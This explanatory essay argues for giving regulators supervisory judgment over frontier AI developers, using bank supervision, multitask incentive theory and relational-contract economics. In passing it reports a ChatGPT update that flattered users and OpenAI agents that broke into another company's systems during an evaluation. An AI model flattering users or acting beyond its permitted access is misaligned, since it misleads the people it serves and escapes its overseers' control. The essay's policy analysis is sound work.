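# Supervisory judgment as a way to reward safety effort that cannot be measured

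## What is supervisory judgment, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Supervisory judgment is a government official's opinion of how well a firm controls its risks. The official has continuing access to the firm's staff and private records, and some freedom to act on what they find. The practice has its longest history in banking. American states supervised banks in the early 1800s, and the federal government followed after the National Banking Act of 1863. Nuclear regulators practise a version of it through inspectors who work full time at power plants. Several writers now propose it for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They argue that much of the work that makes a dangerous activity safer cannot be measured in a way that a regulator could write into a rule.

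When a developer is about to release a model, a regulator can require it to run a particular evaluation (a standard test for, say, the ability to help with a cyberattack), publish a framework of safety commitments, and report any serious incident within a fixed number of days. An official can check all of this from the company's filings. But the official cannot tell from them how hard the testers looked for failures that nobody had listed in advance, whether someone investigated a doubtful result or reran the test until it looked normal, or whether the safety team's objection changed the release decision. Unmeasurable effort is work of this kind that reduces risk but that no available metric records reliably.

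OpenAI ran into the difference in 2025 when it updated ChatGPT. The update did well in evaluations and in A/B tests, which compare users of the new version with users of the old, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's own account, its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. The company went with the good test results over the testers' unease, then later withdrew the update and said launching it had been the wrong call. The launch would still have complied with a rule that required companies to run their evaluations.

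OpenAI then began adding a sycophancy evaluation to its release process, so work that can't be checked at one point can become checkable later. But in this case the change came only after the failure and covered only sycophancy, so there is still no check for faults that nobody has identified yet.

It is at least as hard to write rules for when to stop. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI staff investigated an alert during an evaluation that June and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, though the company later said that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A rule to halt at every alert would bring testing to a standstill, while a rule to halt "when the evidence warrants it" would still leave the decision to the judgment of the people on call.

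One reply is to count more things. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record their consequential decisions and publish how many were challenged and how many changed as a result. It treats the number of changed decisions as the most telling figure about control. That number would be useful but hard to interpret. A low count might mean that managers ignore the safety team, or that they bring it sensible plans to begin with, and a company could raise the count by proposing something reckless and then trimming it. The paper also warns of companies that log a challenge after the decision, so that the record shows dissent that could not have changed anything. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to read the file and talk to the people in it, and the paper's own scheme gives the full record to a supervisor.

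### Rules, enforcement, audit and supervision

Supervision is oversight by officials who have continuing access to a firm's non-public information and discretion over how to act on it, meaning that they may decide a case by judgment where no rule dictates the answer. It differs from regulation by rule, in which an authority states in advance and in general terms what firms must do. It also differs from enforcement, which starts when officials suspect a breach; they collect proof, put it before a court or tribunal, and seek a penalty. In an audit, an outside party checks a firm's records or practices against a stated standard, usually at intervals, and gives an opinion that the firm may or may not have to act on.

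People often confuse supervision with regulation. The banking historians Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) argue in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* that the two are as different as regulation and legislation. They compare two official definitions of supervision from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The 1954 definition listed eleven functions, including advising banks and requiring managers to correct unsound conditions found in an examination. The 2016 definition described monitoring and inspecting banks to ensure that they comply with the rules. Conti-Brown and Vanatta consider the later definition a mistake because it reduces supervision to checking compliance. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the 2016 text also asked that a bank operate "in a safe and sound manner", and deciding what counts as safe and sound takes a lot of judgment. But they are right that a supervisor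 may press a bank to change a practice that breaks no rule.

Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who used to oversee bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, sees judgment about conduct that the rules fail to reach as the distinctive part of supervision. Workplace-safety officers and municipal building inspectors also enter premises, but they go in to see whether someone has broken a rule. Tarullo classes such visits as enhanced rule enforcement in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (July 2026).

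In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes two elements of the idea, information-gathering and discretionary authority. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for more data at any time. They can also offer informal advice, ask for a change in practice, delay a product, or escalate to formal penalties. Bennett, who has also written on supervising AI companies, emphasizes continuity, arguing that periodic inspections and standard reports are not enough in a fast-moving industry and that officials need to build up knowledge of one particular company over time. A desk in the company's building may help, but Bennett treats it as optional.

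Supervision is weaker if it lacks either inside access or the power to act. Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 studying how its agents had broken into another company's systems. As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI let them in voluntarily. A supervisor would have had a right to be there and could have come back in the autumn. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that evaluators can still only look and warn. An official with wide powers but no inside access would have to act on press reports and whatever the company chose to disclose.

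Wills notes that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or become deferential to the firms they supervise, and that companies may not know how to comply. His full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore limits supervision to cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the risks of discretion, and where supervision could actually achieve it. Whether frontier AI is such a case depends a good deal on how much of the important safety work cannot be covered by rules.

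### What an insider can see and a court cannot

Economists call a fact observable if an informed insider can see it, and verifiable if the insider can also prove it to a court or some other outsider. A colleague who sat through a week of safety testing may know that the team made little real effort, but would have trouble proving it because the logs show forty hours of testing either way.

Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend use this distinction to separate regulation from supervision. Their post *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, assumes that regulators can act only on "hard" information, such as a bank's lines of business or the adequacy of its capital. Supervisors can also use soft information, which comes from interviews, documents and close contact and is hard to reduce to numbers.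 One example is whether a bank's risk managers appear to be on the sidelines when important decisions come up, which is close to the question about the AI safety team's objection. Their slides for the New York Fed (2016) associate regulation with hard, verifiable information and supervision with soft, observable information.

The pairing is practical because a firm can contest a penalty under a rule, and the regulator then has to prove the breach to somebody who wasn't there. A supervisor who has seen a problem can quietly ask for a change, or look harder at the firm next year, without having to prove it. Soft information is only roughly the same as unverifiable information. An email in which an executive overrules the safety team is soft information, and a judge can read it as well as anyone, but the judge will struggle to decide whether overruling them was reasonable on the evidence of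 that week. The drawback of relying on supervisors is that outsiders who cannot verify the firm's effort cannot easily verify the supervisor's opinion of it either.

Risk is harder to measure than effort. Tarullo compares bank regulation with pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency can measure a plant's chimney emissions and compare them with a legal limit. No agency could enforce a rule capping a bank's risk of failure at 1 per cent, because nobody inside or outside the bank can observe that risk. Regulators use measurable proxies instead, mainly how much capital and ready cash a bank holds.

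Surrogates leave gaps, as one of Tarullo's examples shows. Early international capital rules required no capital against credit lines of up to one year but substantial capital against longer ones, so banks wrote a large share of their lines for just under a year. These lines complied with the rule, but the banks carried more risk than its drafters had assumed. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the New York Fed noticed it and wrote about it. Tarullo has also heard that some banks now offer lines that are "uncommitted" on paper while informally assuring customers that the money will be there. Banks don't formally report such lines to regulators, so an official would need close contact with the bank to learn of them.

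Capital rules also rest on the assumption that a bank checks its borrowers competently. An evaluation rule for AI rests on a similar assumption, since a test for a dangerous ability is worth little if staff don't try hard to elicit it. AI regulators would also have less evidence to work from than bank regulators, who set capital charges from the past performance of each class of asset. There is no comparable record of AI disasters from which to estimate how much protection a given test result provides.

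Punishing bad outcomes is a poor substitute for assessing effort, because a single outcome provides very little information. A prudent bank with alert supervisors can still fail through bad luck, and a reckless one can survive for years. In the model behind the Liberty Street Economics post, it is nearly impossible to infer from one failure what the bank or its supervisors did wrong. When the outcome is a catastrophe, the lesson also comes too late to be much use. A firm held accountable only for what others can measure also has reason to shift its effort toward those things, which economists call the multitask problem.

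### What has to be true for the remedy to work

Supervision gets around the verification problem by letting an official act on what a well-placed insider can see. This changes how a firm behaves only if three conditions hold. The supervisor must be able to tell good effort from bad. The supervisor must also be able to attach consequences to that judgment that are large enough for the firm to care about and moderate enough for an official to use. Finally, the firm must believe that the consequences will follow when it decides how much effort to make.

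A small calculation ties the conditions together. Say that careful work costs a firm *c*. The supervisor gives a bad finding to a careless firm with probability *p* and, by mistake, to a careful firm with probability *q*. Acting on a bad finding costs the firm *L*, and the firm thinks there is a probability *b* that the supervisor will act. Careful work then pays when

*b* × (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

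Because the terms on the left are multiplied together, firms have no reason to take care if the supervisor cannot tell them apart (*p* equal to *q*) or if they do not believe the threat, however large the penalty. Otherwise, an increase in one term can make up for a decrease in another. If the supervisor judges correctly 80 per cent of the time, *p* − *q* is 0.6, and a firm that half believes the threat will take care once the penalty exceeds about 3.3 times the cost of care.

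Heavier penalties are a poor substitute for accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 firms are careless and the same supervisor examines all 100. She gives bad findings to 16 of the 20 careless firms and 16 of the 80 careful ones. Half of her bad findings are wrong, so raising the penalty would also punish those careful firms more. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend include both kinds of mistake in their model, clean reports on troubled banks and bad reports on sound ones.

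Early federal bank supervisors lacked penalties that fit the problems they found. The Comptroller of the Currency, who chartered and examined national banks from the 1860s, could put a bank into receivership if it broke the law, but had few milder options. According to Tarullo, closing a bank over a modest breach would often have deprived the local economy of credit, so the Comptroller sometimes let breaches pass. When a bank took imprudent but legal risks and ignored the examiner's advice, the Comptroller had no legal remedy. Congress began adding intermediate remedies in 1966, and bank supervisors now also use ratings that carry consequences of their own.

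A supervisor can have the power to punish a firm without the firm believing it will, because the supervisor's interests change once the firm has acted. In the Liberty Street Economics account, a bank first chooses how much risk to take, and the supervisor then sees a signal of that choice and decides how to intervene. By then a mild response may well be sensible, since the bank has already taken the risk and harsh treatment could do more damage than it prevents. Committing in advance to a harsher response would make banks more careful. But supervision's main advantage over a rule is the freedom to fit the response to the case, and that freedom also lets banks expect leniency.

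## Why do measured targets draw effort away from unmeasured safety work?

A safety team has limited hours before a release, so rewarding measured work can draw time away from unmeasured work. This is the multitask problem, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard economic model of it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They found that the best policy can be to offer no reward for the measured work.

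Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters said that teachers would work harder. Opponents said that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking to drill the basic skills in the exam, and that a fixed salary would be better. Earlier models could not capture this argument because the worker in them had only one task, so the main drawback of a strong incentive was that it exposed the worker to bad luck. With two tasks, an incentive also changes how the worker divides their attention.

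In the model, an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks. Because time and energy are limited, effort on either task makes effort on the other harder. The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more would only just make up for the added strain. When the employer raises the reward for the measured task, the worker does more of it. The unmeasured task then becomes harder, and since its reward has stayed the same, the worker does less of it.

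### A worked example

Let *m* be an AI developer's effort on measured safety work, such as required evaluations, and let *u* be its effort on unmeasured work, such as looking for failures that nobody has specified. Together they cost the developer

*m*²/2 + *u*²/2 + 0.5*mu*

and they are worth *m* + 2*u* to the public. The last term of the cost makes the two tasks compete. The 2 means that a unit of unmeasured effort does twice as much good as a unit of measured effort.

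Let *g* be the developer's gain from each unit of measured effort and *h* its gain from each unit of unmeasured effort. Both are 0.5 even without a regulator, because an accident would hurt the company's reputation and its staff care about doing the work well. The developer sets the cost of a little more effort on each task equal to the gain:

*m* + 0.5*u* = *g*

*u* + 0.5*m* = *h*

Solving these gives

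*m* = (4*g* − 2*h*)/3

*u* = (4*h* − 2*g*)/3

| Policy | *g* | *h* | *m* | *u* | Value to the public | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Reward for tests only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| Reward for tests and judged effort | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 0.54 |

When the regulator rewards only tests, measured effort more than doubles, so the company looks much safer by that measure. But unmeasured effort almost disappears, and the public is no better off even though the company's costs have more than doubled. If a supervisor's judgment also raises the reward for unmeasured effort to 0.9, the company puts substantial effort into both and the value rises to 1.8.

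The reward for tests achieved nothing because substituting the solutions for *m* and *u* into *m* + 2*u* cancels every term in *g* and leaves 2*h*. As long as the developer does some of each kind of work, the public's benefit depends only on the reward for the unmeasured kind.

The cancellation is exact only because of the numbers chosen. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, which is worth as much to the public as the unit gained. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the best extra reward for the measured task is proportional to the value of a unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. Here that is 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero. If unmeasured effort were worth 3 a unit, the regulator would do better to discourage testing, and if it were worth 1, a modest reward for testing would be right. More accurate tests would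 not change the answer in this example, because accuracy only scales a result that is already zero.

This result depends on the assumption that the cost includes the term 0.5*mu*. Without that term, raising the reward for tests from 0.5 to 0.9 would leave unmeasured effort unchanged and raise the value from 1.5 to 1.9. The assumption looks reasonable in the weeks before a release, when the same few specialists have to do both jobs. It is weaker over a year or two, because the company can hire more people. It could even be wrong, since running a required test sometimes turns up an odd result that leads to an unlisted problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for cases like this, where work on one task helps with the other, and the employer should then reward the measured task more strongly.

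The result also requires the developer to do some unmeasured work voluntarily. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in a footnote that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without being paid extra for it. If *h* were zero, the developer would do no unmeasured work under any policy, and a reward for tests would be a pure gain. So people who think AI companies do very little safety work voluntarily have less reason to worry that targets will crowd it out.

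### When weak incentives are best

A regulator could also reach 1.8 by raising the reward for tests to 1.8. The developer would then do no unmeasured work, and its effort would cost three times as much as under the policy with judgment. This is possible only because, in the example, enough testing can make up for a complete lack of searching.

Holmstrom and Milgrom drop that assumption in their example of a homeowner hiring a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, the builder puts all his effort into speed. The flat fee is therefore best, even for a builder who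 doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, so they can reward speed without losing quality.

Paying people for measured results has backfired at several companies. At Sears, mechanics earned commission on the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and they misled customers into paying for repairs they didn't need. Sears abolished the plan in 1992, after California officials prepared to close its repair shops across the state. At Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady earnings growth. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), who collected these cases in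 *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, blame the choice of measure rather than performance pay itself.

One alternative to weak incentives is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. An AI regulator could have an outside laboratory run the required evaluations and leave the developer's own team free to search. This would ease the competition for the specialists' hours, but the tasks would still compete for money, computing power and time before release, because the developer's managers would decide how much of each the internal team gets.

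Employers could also measure more of the work, but IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* explains why this often fails in jobs such as software engineering, science and management, where nobody can fully specify the tasks in advance. The employer would need to measure every task and choose a weight for each, and the resulting scheme may be too complicated for employees to understand.

### Combining metrics with judgment

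Most employers instead use subjective evaluation, an assessment that rests on the assessor's judgment and that no third party can check. They often combine it with metrics. Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker, is famous for paying workers by the piece. But according to Baker and colleagues, about half of a worker's pay in a typical year came from a bonus based on management's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

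Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw (2017) studied an international law firm whose team leaders concentrated on hours they could bill to clients and neglected building up the firm. The firm weakened the reward for billable hours and added subjective evaluation to its pay formula. Team leaders then spent more time on non-billable work and passed billable work to their teams. The recorded hours do not show whether they led well.

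Metrics and judgment don't always work well together. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, a worker's contribution is observable but not verifiable. A second measure is verifiable but flawed, because useful work raises it on some days and useless work raises it on others. The firm can contract to pay a bonus based on this metric and promise another based on its own judgment. Once the work is done, the firm is tempted to call it poor and keep the promised bonus. It pays that bonus only if cheating would cost it more in future profits, because the worker would never trust its promises again.

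A good metric reduces what a firm loses by breaking a promise to pay bonuses based on a supervisor's judgment. If a contract based on the metric alone would be profitable, the firm can break its promise and fall back on that contract. When the metric is good enough, no judgment bonus is credible, even one that would have produced better work than the metric does. A metric too poor to use alone has the opposite effect. It gives the firm nothing to fall back on, but a small bonus based on it still makes the relationship somewhat more profitable. The firm then has more to lose by breaking its promise, so it can credibly promise a larger judgment bonus.

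Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that discounts the future at 8 per cent a year. If a judgment bonus of 1 would produce ideal effort, their formulas give a largest credible bonus of about 0.69 when there is no metric. As an initially useless metric improves, that bonus rises, reaching about 0.74 when the metric becomes good enough to use alone. It then falls as the metric improves further, and reaches zero while the metric is still far from perfect.

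Unlike this firm, a regulator does not pay rewards out of its own profits, and whether a developer would believe its promises is a separate question. But the regulator faces a similar temptation, because an agency that can manage with test results alone loses little by ignoring its supervisors' judgments. It has more reason to keep using both tests and judgments when tests capture only a small part of a developer's safety effort.

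The best direct comparison of the two kinds of reward is *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2025), which randomly assigned 234 private schools in Pakistan to three pay plans. In one group, every teacher got a 5 per cent raise. In the other two, raises ranged from 0 to 10 per cent depending on the teacher's rank within the school. One of these groups ranked teachers by their managers' judgment, and the other by their pupils' progress on tests. The three plans cost the schools the same amount.

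Raises based on test scores and raises based on supervisors' judgment both increased test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. However, in a 20-minute observation, teachers with test-based raises spent 0.76 minutes on test preparation, compared with 0.14 minutes for teachers with flat raises. They also lectured, yelled and punished more. Their pupils reported less love of learning than pupils in schools with judgment-based raises, and more of them wanted to change schools. Across all the measures of pupils' social and emotional development, the gap between these two groups of pupils was only 0.05 standard deviations and barely significant. The trial supports the multitask model, but the harm from test-based pay was modest over one year.

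Teachers also thought that working harder was more likely to raise their pay under a manager's judgment than under test scores, which depend on many things a teacher can't control. But judged raises had no detectable effect on test scores under the fifth of managers whom teachers considered least accurate. Managers in this school system observed classes about twice as often as American principals do, so judgment may be less effective where supervisors see less of the work.

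### How judgment goes wrong

Subjective ratings tend to suffer from what economists call leniency and compression. As Kusterer and Sliwka put it, average ratings exceed average performance, and ratings vary less than performance does. *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Inequality Aversion* models both as the result of a supervisor caring about her subordinates' feelings. Because they dislike being worse off than their colleagues, she rates them generously and nearly alike.

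Supervisors may also compress ratings for reasons other than kindness. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, consider a supervisor whose managers penalize him when his rating differs from their own impression of the worker. To avoid the penalty, he reports his best guess of their impression. Suppose half of the variation in his observations is noise. If a worker seems 10 points above expectations, he guesses that the managers saw 5 points above and reports that. If a worker seems 10 points below, he reports 5 below. Checking the supervisor's ratings therefore makes them less informative in one way, though it also discourages him from distorting them in others.

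Favouritism is the distortion that Prendergast and Topel mainly have in mind. Their supervisor likes some workers and dislikes others, and he gets satisfaction from affecting their pay. In their model his bias equals

(how much he likes the worker) × (how much pay depends on his rating) / (his penalty for visible bias)

If twice as much pay depends on the rating, the bias doubles. Prendergast and Topel use this to explain why firms often keep incentive pay weak and rely heavily on seniority, which is a poor measure of effort but can't be distorted by supervisors.

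This problem also affects the supervision of firms. If doubling the penalty made supervisors so biased that they were only half as good at telling careless firms from careful ones, firms would have no more reason to take care than before.

Some evidence suggests that ratings become more biased when more depends on them. In the Pakistani schools, when raises were at stake, managers rated men about 10 per cent higher than women with similar teaching and results. Andrabi and Brown report no such gap when managers gave ratings only as feedback. Monitoring teachers more often reduced the bias considerably, probably because managers who had seen more of the work had to guess less.

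A worker can also distort the judgment by telling the assessor what the assessor already believes. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this can happen even when the assessor wants the truth. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who asks an employee to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. The boss has a rough estimate and wants the employee to work hard on a better one. If neither will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to his own estimate. The employee then has a reason to find out what the boss thinks and shift the reported estimate towards it. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay in order to get honest reports.

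A supervisor of AI developers could easily end up in the boss's position. If she is known to worry about cyberattacks, a developer will get more credit for finding a cyberattack risk than for finding a strange result she doesn't understand. The true risk may stay unknown for years, so nothing would correct her.

de Janvry, He and colleagues (2020), in *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, tested how far employees go to please whoever rates them. They ran an experiment with 3,785 junior civil servants in two Chinese provinces, who each worked under both a party leader and an administrative leader. A good evaluation could lead to a permanent job, and there were many ways to seek one, such as making the supervisor's coffee or collecting his children from school. The researchers chose one of the two leaders at random to be the evaluator. They told some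 employees which one it was at the start of the year and kept the others guessing until the end.

*Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (VoxDev, 2022) reports that when employees knew which of two leaders would evaluate them, that leader rated them 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other did. When they didn't know, the gap was only 0.02. Colleagues also rated the work of employees who didn't know more highly, at 5.34 compared with 5.12, which suggests that those who knew had spent working time currying favour. A supervisory agency could copy the design by having two officials follow each company and deciding late which of them will write the rating.

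Much of this influence looked like work rather than flattery. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (2022), a later version of the study, found that employees partly shifted their effort towards tasks that mattered more to the evaluator and that he could see more easily. This recreated the multitask problem, with effort drawn to what the evaluator noticed instead of what a metric measured.

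Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, found signs of the same thing at a German retail bank, where branch managers divided a bonus pool among their staff by judgment, without figures on what each person had sold. In Manthei and Sliwka's model, a manager with limited time watches the most profitable products most closely, so staff neglect the others. The bank then gave managers in some branches each employee's profit figures and told them to set individual targets. Profits rose by more than 5 per cent in the larger branches, where managers had more people to watch, and the gains came mainly from products that had previously sold less.

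The bank could measure nearly everything it wanted from a sale, but an AI regulator cannot measure safety as fully. Still, managers of large teams gained most, which suggests that a supervisor could rely on test results for the work that tests can measure and spend her limited time on the rest.

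## When will a firm believe that unmeasured effort will be rewarded?

Suppose a regulator tells an AI developer that it will treat developers more leniently if they search hard for failures nobody has listed. No court could enforce this promise, because outsiders could not verify how hard a developer had searched. The developer has to decide whether to believe the promise before spending money on the search.

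Economists call such an arrangement a relational contract, an unwritten understanding that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship. Companies rely on these understandings even when they also have detailed written contracts. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) mentions a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union that still had important gaps, which the two sides covered with informal agreements. The parties can adapt an informal agreement as they learn more, but it lasts only if each side would lose more by ending the relationship than it would gain by breaking its word.

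### How large a promise can be

Take an employer who promises a worker a bonus at the end of the year for good work. Let *S* be the yearly surplus, the amount by which the understanding leaves the two of them better off than they would be without it. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of 1 received a year from now. If the employer withholds the bonus, the worker will never trust another promise, and the surplus disappears from next year onwards. That loss is worth

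*S* × *d* + *S* × *d*² + *S* × *d*³ + … = *S* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

so the employer will pay only if

bonus ≤ *S* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

With *S* at 10 and *d* at 0.95, the largest bonus the worker should believe in is 10 × 0.95/0.05, or 190. If each year brings a 20 per cent chance that new leadership will void the understanding, the surplus continues to the next year only 80 per cent of the time, so *d* falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the largest credible bonus falls to about 32. This is a drop of about five-sixths, even though the work is worth as much as before and nobody has become less honest.

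Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, also include the chance that a relationship will end in the discount rate, and they collect evidence that people behave roughly as the condition predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Dal Bó, players cooperated more when their game was more likely to continue. In Vietnam in the 1990s, suppliers gave customers more time to pay when few similar suppliers were nearby and a customer who didn't pay would therefore have trouble replacing them.

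Governments break understandings too. Gibbons and Henderson cite a study by Guriev and colleagues that found 98 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil assets across 161 countries between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalize when high oil prices made the assets more tempting to seize and when political institutions were weak. A safety agency is probably most tempted to break its promise after an accident, when the public wants someone punished and past leniency looks like negligence. A firm that expects the agency to give in will discount the promise from the start. In some of the models that Gibbons and Henderson describe, partners who can't sustain full cooperation at such moments can still sustain partial cooperation. A modest promise that the agency would keep even after a scandal may therefore motivate a firm more than a generous one it would break.

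Employers can also use a fixed salary, which a safety agency cannot pay a firm. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, the salary can shift the surplus between the two sides until each has enough to lose, so only the total matters. Without such payments, the agency's promises depend on what the agency itself would lose. If it receives only 2 of the 10 units of surplus, it could credibly promise to give up as many as 38 units to keep its word, or about 6 if new leadership might void the understanding. The firm also has to guess what the relationship is worth to the agency. Halac (2012) studies this problem for employers and workers who do not both know the value of their relationship.

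Strictly, the condition limits the gap between the best and worst treatment, because the worker may also be tempted to leave rather than accept a penalty. Jonathan Levin worked out how best to use a limited gap in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). If neither side minds risk, the strongest incentive comes from paying the full bonus for results above a single threshold and nothing for results below it. Dividing the same credible reward into many small steps would weaken the incentive.

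### When the two sides disagree about the work

All of this assumes that the employer and the worker see the same performance. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (Macleod, 2003) considers what happens when each forms a private opinion and the two may differ.

If the employer gains whatever the worker loses, the employer is tempted to call good work poor. Lang (2023) quotes Macleod's conclusion that honest reports are impossible under such a contract. A bad report has to destroy some value or send it to someone else. The employer could set aside the same sum in every case, then pay it to the worker if the work is good and to a third party if it is poor. Levin's solution was to end the relationship after a bad report, even though both sides would rather continue.

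The prospect of conflict can also keep an employer honest, because a worker who believes she did well and gets a bad report may resist or stop cooperating. Honest reports never provoke her if the two always agree about the work, but when they often disagree, even honest bad reports cause conflict. Under the best contract, the employer then avoids giving bad reports for middling work, so pay varies less than it would with verifiable measures. In the extreme case, where the worker's opinion is no guide to the employer's, only the very worst evaluation lowers her pay.

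Supervisors can therefore compress ratings as a sensible way to limit disputes, as well as out of kindness or caution. But a firm then gets no extra credit for improving from adequate to excellent work, which is a serious drawback if preventing a disaster takes excellent work.

A regulator is in a somewhat better position than Macleod's employer, because fines usually go to the public treasury and the agency saves no money by falsely reporting poor performance. But an official who gains nothing from either a good or a bad report also has little reason to look closely. A firm that feels misjudged can still retaliate, for example by answering questions through lawyers and volunteering nothing, which would deprive the supervisor of much of the soft information her judgment depends on.

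### Agreeing on what good work is

A firm may trust a regulator to keep its promise and still misunderstand what the promise is. Gibbons and Henderson call these the problems of credibility and clarity. They think clarity is at least as important and may take much longer to achieve.

Their clearest example comes from the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which bought the American investment bank First Boston. For two years the whole industry did badly, and the Americans accepted low bonuses similar to those at other banks. In the third year First Boston improved but still did worse than its competitors. Credit Suisse raised the bonuses, though not to the level other banks were paying. The Swiss owners thought the rule had always been to pay for performance, while the bankers thought it had been to match the market. Until then, both rules had led to similar bonuses. Credit Suisse kept to its policy,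 and many prominent bankers left.

A regulator and a developer could have a similar misunderstanding for years. Suppose the regulator means to reward developers for searching thoroughly for problems, but the developer thinks the reward is for having few of them. Their expectations will match as long as thorough searches find little. When a search finds something alarming, the developer will expect trouble, while the regulator will expect a prompt report.

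At Toyota, any assembly-line worker can pull a cord to warn of a problem, and the line may stop if the supervisor can't fix it. Workers and supervisors need to agree on which problems justify pulling the cord and what should happen to someone who pulls it by mistake. Workers stop pulling it if supervisors punish honest mistakes, but they can use it to get a rest if supervisors never object. A safety team that can halt an evaluation would need a similar understanding with its managers, and the company would need one with its supervisor.

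The drug company Merck had to judge work that often produces nothing. It wanted its scientists to behave almost like academics while also helping to discover drugs, and it couldn't write a formula for the right balance. Gibbons and Henderson describe a good manager there as one who rewards excellent science even if no drug results. But a lazy scientist can blame a lack of results on bad luck. The same problem arises when a team searches a model for unknown dangers and finds none. Its supervisor has to know enough about the work to tell whether the search was good.

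Written guidance helps only up to a point. Gibbons and Henderson discuss a model by Ellison and Holden in which an employer and a worker cannot discuss some situations until they have been through them together. In another model, by Chassang, the worker knows which methods are productive but the employer does not. When an untried method fails, the employer can't tell bad luck from shirking and punishes the worker anyway. Once a method has succeeded, later failures no longer raise suspicion. Because trying new methods risks such punishment, the two may settle on familiar ones and stop learning. This is worrying for safety work meant to find new kinds of failure, since a firm might keep using the search methods its supervisor already trusts.

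Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, tested experimentally whether agreeing on general principles makes relationships more resilient. They encouraged some pairs of participants to state principles, then changed the circumstances in a way the pairs had not foreseen. This encouragement helped more pairs settle on the efficient quality immediately after the change. But it did not help them agree on the price, and the resulting conflicts prevented any lasting gain. A regulator and a firm could likewise agree on what careful work looks like but then disagree about how much credit it deserves.

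### What a regulator can offer instead of a bonus

Regulators can't pay bonuses, but they can offer lighter scrutiny, faster approval and restraint in penalties. Bank supervisors already reward firms partly in these ways. Faster approval may be the safest of the three if the official still makes every necessary check, since the firm gains time but no extra freedom to be careless. Only an agency whose permission the firm needs can offer it.

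Lighter scrutiny has a more troublesome logic, which Winston Harrington worked out in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain a puzzle. *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) summarizes the puzzle. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the firms it did pursue could expect penalties small compared with the cost of complying. Firms still complied much of the time.

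Harrington's model divides firms into a lightly inspected group and a heavily inspected one. Garvie and Keeler note that a first offence brings no fine but moves the firm into the heavily inspected group. Further violations there bring fines, while a firm that an inspector finds complying may return to the lightly inspected group.

Suppose that complying costs a firm 10 a year and the law caps the fine at 10. Inspectors visit 10 per cent of firms a year in the light group and 50 per cent in the heavy group. A firm in the heavy group that passes an inspection has a 40 per cent chance of returning to the light group. Breaking the rules in the heavy group carries an expected fine of only 5, which is too little to make compliance worthwhile on its own. But a firm that complies also has a 20 per cent chance of being in the light group next year. At a discount factor of 0.95, being in the light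 group is worth about 30 more to the firm than being in the heavy group, so that chance is worth about 5.7. Complying therefore brings a benefit of 10.7 for a cost of 10, so the firm complies whenever it is in the heavy group and never pays a fine.

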